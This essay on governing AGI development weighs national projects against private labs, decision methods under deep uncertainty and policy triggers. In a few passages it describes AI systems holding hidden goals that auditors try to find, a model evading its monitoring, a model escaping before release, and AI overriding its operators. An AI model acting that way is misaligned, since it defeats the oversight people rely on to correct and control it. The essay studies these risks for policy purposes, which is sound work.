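Leaving AGI to lightly regulated companies could concentrate power as much as a state project if one company got far enough ahead of the others. Its leaders would be less accountable than a president. Until a company has that lead, its leaders are less dangerous than a president, because they have no army or police force and the government can still arrest them. A single state project would put the best AI, the army and the police under one person.

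### Safeguards and their record

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, no matter who asks, and military systems to refuse illegal orders. Companies have begun to try a voluntary version. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the company can rewrite that document, and developers can't yet guarantee that a model will follow it. Congress could write such a rule into law, though a gradual takeover might consist of steps that were each legal or that no court had yet ruled on.

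Letting an AI system override its operators on constitutional grounds would also make it harder to control, and harder to correct when it is wrong. A reasonable compromise would allow the system to decline an order but never to act against the person who gave it.

Auditors would need to find secret loyalties before a model went into use. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested a similar task by training a model with a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a company's product might therefore miss a secret loyalty. The hidden goal in the experiment was fairly harmless, and the researchers had not tried very hard to conceal it.

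The United States has long required two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile, which makes it very hard for one rogue officer to start a war. But this rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch alone. An AGI project that copied it exactly would have the same weakness, so the rule would have to apply to the president too, for example by requiring a second approval from someone the president can't dismiss. Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI couldn't spread through all their systems.

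Congress has overseen secret programmes through its intelligence committees since the 1970s, when an inquiry found that the agencies had been spying on Americans for decades. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was wrong, but he couldn't say so because the programme was classified. The public learned the truth three months later from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

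Legislators who know about abuses need a lawful way to tell voters, and staff need similar protection. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a lower bar than the "substantial and specific danger" that current law requires. She would also let dissenting employees stay anonymous by speaking through a representative.

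Oversight by executive order is easy to reverse. President Biden's 2023 order made companies tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Allies could also act as a check, but one precedent is discouraging. In a secret agreement at Quebec in 1943, the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb without Britain's consent, which Britain gave in July 1945. A year later Congress, which didn't know about the agreement, cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Britain gave up its veto in 1948. A promise to allies is a weak check if the legislature hasn't approved it and the leading country no longer needs their help.

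Forethought has studied a more encouraging model, Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Washington began with about 61% of the votes, but for important decisions it needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. An AGI coalition with the same rule would treat the technology as commercial infrastructure and keep Washington from acting alone, although it might need only one or two compliant allies. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, but presents the work as unfinished. Unlike satellites, AGI might also give one member the means to ignore the others. Allies would have more influence over an AGI project if they had their own staff inside it and some of its chips on their territory.

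### Consent and secrecy

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view. The question was about pace, so it doesn't show what people would think of a national project. Someone could want slower progress and still prefer the United States to lead. But a government that set out to race would be doing something few voters had asked for.

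A democracy can sometimes legitimately pursue a project despite public objections. Polls in the 1960s often found that Americans thought the country was spending too much on space, but Congress voted on NASA's budget in public every year, and voters could punish the politicians who supported it. They couldn't do that with the Manhattan Project because it was secret. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing in secret undermines the moral authority the United States would claim for winning, because the public would have no say in how the project distributed power.

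A national project could keep its model weights secret to protect them from theft and still publish who can give the system orders, what it must refuse to do and who can shut it down. That information would be of little use to a spy, and it would let voters judge the part of the project that affects them most. The government hasn't started well, since it kept even the text of August's voluntary framework for frontier models private.

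### What would settle it

Independent testers could give frontier models illegal orders that appear to come from the president or the company's chief executive, and see whether the models refuse. They would have to test the versions that armed forces and intelligence agencies use as well as the public ones. If models refused reliably, and kept refusing after someone with access to the weights had tried to retrain them, a single project would be much less dangerous.

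The gap between a laboratory's best internal models and the best models available to outsiders would indicate whether competition still limits any one developer. If that gap grew from months to years of effective progress, Forethought's argument for several projects would be much weaker, because one company would already have the advantage that a state monopoly would have. If the gap stayed small, merging the laboratories would remove a working check on each developer.

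Several laboratories under state oversight would be the safest of the three arrangements only if the laboratories and the state could each check the other's power. The courts and Congress will provide evidence on whether they can. Private laboratories are a real check on the state if they can refuse government requests and win in court when officials punish them. If Congress passes a law with licensed evaluators and a regulator blocks a model over its developer's objections, the state is a real check on the laboratories too.

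## How to choose when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody yet knows whether the first country with AGI could dominate the others, how China would respond to an American crash programme, or whether developers could keep control of what they built. Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. A government can't wait for them to agree, because leaving AI to the companies is also a choice. Several methods can guide the decision, and the conflicts in their advice help show which unknowns matter most.

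### Betting on the rival's reaction

The most familiar method is to weight each outcome's payoff by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after counting the risks of a race, assign a country a payoff of 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and *q* the chance that the rival races if the country races.

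Holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 3*p*. Racing is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Racing is therefore better only if *q* − *p* is below 1/3, meaning that racing raises the chance that the rival races by less than about 33 percentage points.

Someone who doubts that AGI would bring a decisive advantage might value racing alone at 3. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*q*, and it is better only if *q* is below 1.5*p*. Two examples show how the answer can change:

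| Chance the rival races if the country holds back (*p*) | Chance the rival races if the country races (*q*) | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

If *q* is 0.9, the two options are equally good when *p* is 0.6. Two analysts who put *p* at 0.55 and 0.65 would therefore give opposite advice, although no intelligence agency could reliably tell those two cases apart.

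The value of racing alone matters little in these examples. Doubling it from 3 to 6 raises the expected value of racing only from 1.2 to 1.5, because the rival races nine times in ten and the country rarely gets to race alone. The value of a mutual race matters much more. If a mutual race is as bad as losing, and so worth 0 instead of 1, the expected value of racing is 3 − 3*q*. Racing can then beat holding back only if it makes the rival *less* likely to race.

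That sensitivity is a problem because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of their payoffs seriously. They also note that their numbers don't reflect how much worse extinction could be than a rival's victory. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same problem. Its race turns into a trust dilemma at a 10% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but at a 1% chance if it is 99 times as bad.

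In the one-shot version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries choose simultaneously, so neither can influence the other. This makes *q* equal to *p*, so, as in the earlier result, racing is never the worse choice. The case for holding back depends on how the rival would react or on a more pessimistic view of a race's consequences.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

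Economists have tried to estimate directly how bad a catastrophe would be. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it much richer but might kill everyone.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year and carries an annual extinction risk *d*. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times as high, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*). Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the value of a year of life after *T* years is *v* + *gT*, where *v* is today's value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6.

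One more year of AI brings a gain of *g* but puts everything already achieved at risk, at an expected cost of *d*(*v* + *gT*). Society should stop when the two are equal:

*g* = *d*(*v* + *gT*), which gives *T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

With annual growth of 10% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the cumulative risk of extinction would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

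Most people would probably find a one-in-three chance of extinction appalling at any income. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. With a risk aversion of 2 (logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1), the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today. Society should stop when this value reaches *g*/*d*, which is 10, so *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level in 4.5 years, with a cumulative risk of 4%. Both sets of results match those in Jones's paper.

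If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever utility function it prefers. Starting is worthwhile only if growth (*g*) is greater than the annual risk (*d*) multiplied by *v*. Growth of 10% justifies an annual risk of up to 1.67%, while the one extra percentage point of growth that Furman expects would justify no more than 0.17%. Nobody can estimate extinction risk that precisely, and Jones calls his own figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up".

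A second version of the model treats AI as a single gamble that permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. At a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 5%. Even infinite income would raise it only to 7%, because a very rich person gains little from becoming richer. But if AI also halved death rates, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. The best argument for taking the gamble is therefore that AI could help people live longer. Many people would still want a lower limit, since Jones treats a 10% chance of losing everyone as no worse than the certain loss of a tenth of the population.

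Jones notes that he leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. His model also leaves out rival countries, which is a more serious omission for a government. In the model, society can end the danger by stopping, but if China carried on, an American halt would remove only part of the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include competitors. Above a critical market size, firms in its model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A cautious public competitor can improve welfare in the model in some circumstances. A government can use Jones's rule to work out how much risk would be worth accepting, but not whether holding back would keep the risk below that level.

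### Comparing policies without probabilities

Minimax regret is a method for choosing a policy without using probabilities. A policy's regret is the gap between its outcome and the outcome of the best available policy in the same circumstances. The method picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

This example compares three policies. Racing means a national programme that puts speed first. Preparing means letting companies develop AI while the state pays for testing, security and emergency planning. Restraint means seeking an agreement with rivals to halt the most dangerous work. The outcomes depend on whether AGI gives a decisive advantage and whether researchers can learn to control it in time. The scores below, from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best imaginable result, are illustrative guesses, not estimates from any study.

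| | Decisive and controllable | Decisive but uncontrollable | Not decisive, controllable | Not decisive, uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Preparing | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Restraint | 30 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret. A government that cared only about the worst case would choose restraint, whose lowest score is 30. A government that gave all four worlds equal weight would also choose restraint, but only narrowly, because restraint averages 52.5 and preparing averages 50.

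The ranking of preparing is sensitive to the scores. Aschenbrenner would probably say that if AGI were decisive and controllable, a country that only prepared would be at the mercy of one that raced. Lowering the score for preparing in that case from 60 to 20 raises its largest regret to 70, which makes it the worst choice.

Under minimax regret, adding or removing an option nobody picks can also change the winner. If Congress ruled out racing, the best score in the decisive and controllable world would fall from 90 to 60. The largest regret from restraint would then drop to 30, below the 40 for preparing. Officials who want a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing which options to show a minister.

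Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for finding the conditions under which each policy fails instead of producing a single ranking. Analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, identify the conditions that the bad outcomes share, change the policy to handle them, and test it again. In an early study of climate policy, a combination of carbon taxes and technology subsidies performed well across a wide range of futures.

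In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty could repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public, partly because they use several models rather than one. A forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, proposes applying these methods to AI.

The illustrative scores can show the idea on a very small scale. If the two uncertainties are independent, the policy with the highest average score depends on their probabilities as follows:

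| Chance that AGI is decisive | Restraint is best if the chance of control is | Preparing is best if it is | Racing is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 52% | above 52% | never |
| 50% | below 54% | 54% to 83% | above 83% |
| 80% | below 55% | never | above 55% |

Preparing is a sensible compromise only while a decisive advantage is in real doubt, and it is never the best choice when that advantage is very likely. On these scores, restraint is best whenever the chance of control is below 50%, however likely a decisive advantage is. Evidence on control should therefore carry more weight than evidence on military advantage, unless a reader's own scores are very different.

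RAND researchers have also proposed a policy close to preparing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. These measures should reduce the temptation to attack and keep more choices open. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of a competitive AI strategy.

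These measures help most against a hostile country, but in the table preparing does worst relative to the alternatives when AGI is decisive and nobody can control it. Better-defended data centres wouldn't help much in that case, and might make the AI harder to shut down. The ability to stop dangerous projects would help more. If it raised preparing's score there from 20 to 30, the largest regret from preparing would fall from 40 to 30.

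### What each choice closes off

When a decision is hard to reverse and new information is coming, keeping options open usually has some value. If AGI is certain to be decisive and there is an even chance that researchers can control it, racing and restraint each have an expected score of 45 on the illustrative scores. A government that could learn whether AGI was controllable before choosing would race if it was and hold back if it wasn't, for an average of 75. Waiting for that information is worthwhile if the delay lowers the score by less than 30 points.

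But waiting is valuable only if it leaves at least one good option, and it may make the options worse. If a rival has caught up by the time the government learns the answer, winning might be worth only 50 instead of 90. The average is then 55, so waiting is still the better choice. If the rival has also become unwilling to accept restraint, and the score for restraint falls from 60 to 20, the average drops to 35 and the government should have acted sooner.

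A government can reverse much of its spending in a race by cancelling contracts and renting its data centres to companies. But it can't undo the theft of model weights, a research discovery or a permanent loss of control over AI, and it can't count on a rival to shut down a programme started in response.

Holding back has irreversible effects too. A country can restart its laboratories, but by then it may have lost its lead, and restarting won't help if its rival has already gained a decisive advantage. Delay can even make later restraint impossible, because limits on hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. A government that wants the option of a treaty in 2030 has to work on verification now.

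Finance theory usually recommends waiting when the outcome of an investment is very uncertain. Competing firms may all delay to avoid an expensive mistake. In *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of the paper on shared catastrophic risk, Tan (2025) argues that this reasoning fails for AGI because waiting doesn't protect a country from its rival's accident.

The value of waiting therefore depends on what a government can learn or fix in the meantime. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which requires scaling up a technology irreversibly, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. In their model, a developer knows more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. They prove that the best worst-case policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the developer can scale up and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.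 It is also the only such policy that a regulator would keep following without a binding commitment. But their model has only one developer, so it doesn't show what to do about a foreign rival that ignores the cap.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) accounts for the rival indirectly, by limiting delay. In its scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed capping this risk at about 1% a month for each company and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

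At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, so the regulator has at most 30 months. By the end, the risk without safety research would be 57 times the ceiling, and the research would have to halve it almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power is devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

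Gan's most useful result concerns a laboratory that spends its first months entirely on safety and then follows its original development schedule. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it could keep to the old pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

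The 75% starting risk is much higher than many experts would accept, and a lower one would leave less to gain. Still, the result shows why a government shouldn't promise both safety and speed before it knows how fast safety research can progress. It also favours pausing early, because a pause that begins after the risk has passed the ceiling can't undo the danger people have already faced.

### A policy with triggers

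A government can combine these methods by starting with steps that are useful in most futures and deciding in advance what evidence would justify going further. It would begin with monitoring and preparation, the least demanding of the five grades of commitment, and move up or down the grades as its estimates changed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a forum that about 80 officials, researchers and company representatives attended in the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive but broadly agreed on "no-regrets" actions that make sense whatever the date. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now, co-organised and helped fund the event, so the forum wasn't a neutral sample of opinion. But the policy options are hard to object to:

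- government teams that can test frontier models independently
- war games and emergency plans for misuse, accidents and loss of control
- a trusted channel through which companies report incidents
- one office to coordinate agencies, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer planning with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain

A government that wants to keep all its choices should add inspection technology, standby contracts for power and chips, and a law from Congress allowing a pause. The contracts would allow a faster national effort later without starting one now.

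Officials also need to know whether the leader's advantage is likely to last. Participants in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Their own views on how long a lead would last affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might destabilise a crisis. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one. A government office could update such an assessment every few months with confidential data from laboratories.

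The following triggers are examples. Their thresholds are illustrative, and officials would need to adjust them as evidence came in.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| New AI generations take less than a month, and followers fall more than a year behind | Protect laboratories from foreign spies and activate some standby contracts |
| China moves most of its AI chips to one or two laboratories and funds AGI as a named goal | Offer inspections and joint limits, and prepare a directed programme in case China refuses |
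| A control method works on three successive generations, including on models with deliberately hidden goals | Raise the cap on training |
| Testers find that a leading model has evaded its monitoring, and nobody can explain how | Halt the largest training runs and propose a joint pause |
| American and Chinese inspectors succeed in a trial at each other's data centres | Negotiate binding limits on training |

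No single line in the table would justify racing. Even if China began to race, the United States should race only if it had a reasonable chance of keeping AGI under control and the lead would be worth the danger. But a serious failure of control alone should be enough to justify slowing development. This is because racing does best in the illustrative scores only when control is fairly likely and the advantage has a good chance of being decisive.

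Any move towards a national programme should expire after a year unless Congress renews it. Otherwise the agencies and contractors that benefit from it will have a strong interest in finding reasons to continue. Safety measures that slow development should also have an expiry date, or they could permanently protect today's leading companies from competition.

Triggers could also influence China. If it believed that starting an AGI programme would cause an American one, and that holding back would not, it would have less reason to start. In the earlier example, reducing *p* from 0.7 to 0.4 doubles the value of holding back from 0.9 to 1.8. The American government would have to publish at least some of its triggers to have this effect. China might then hide its activities or stay just below a threshold, so the more sensitive measurements should remain secret.

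### Warnings that come too late, and caution on both sides

The most obvious weakness of a trigger is that it may go off too late. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that dangerous abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that a model could escape or have its weights stolen before public release. She recommends a large gap between the level of ability that staff must report and the level at which development must stop.

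The gap needed depends on how fast AI improves and how slowly the government moves. Suppose officials want rules in place before METR's time horizon reaches a working month, about 170 hours. At the latest growth rate, the horizon grows 5.7-fold in nine months. If the government needs nine months to act, it has to start when the horizon reaches about 30 hours, just above November's 27 hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, the government would have to start at about 7.5 hours, a level AI has already passed.

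A government can respond faster if it passes the necessary law in advance and rehearses using it. But if AI went from harmless to uncontrollable within one training run, no reporting threshold would help, and only a limit on the run would prevent disaster. Anyone who thinks such a jump is likely has good reason to want restraint before there is clear evidence of danger. Opponents can fairly reply that restrictions imposed before there is evidence could block useful technology indefinitely.

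A timely warning may still not change behaviour. If Tan is right that even a serious accident wouldn't stop the race, each government might blame the other's carelessness or conclude that it had to hurry. The response to an accident should therefore include an immediate offer of a joint pause, with inspection terms that diplomats have already drafted.

The other objection is harder to answer. Telling a government to avoid the worst case doesn't help if people disagree about which case is worst. Supporters of restraint fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, while supporters of racing fear a permanent dictatorship, so both sides can claim to be cautious.

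Caution can cause a race between two countries that both care about safety. Tan calls this "benevolent preemption" in *The Suicide Region*. Suppose US leaders believe their own country's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and China's has a 30% chance. They will feel responsible for building AGI first. If Chinese leaders believe the reverse, both countries will hurry. If haste raises the true risk to 35%, the winner's system will be more dangerous than either government feared its rival's would be.

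A government that races to build AGI because it doubts its rival will be careful enough should be able to say what evidence would convince it otherwise. It should also give the rival that kind of evidence about its own laboratories, since the rival may be racing for the same reason.
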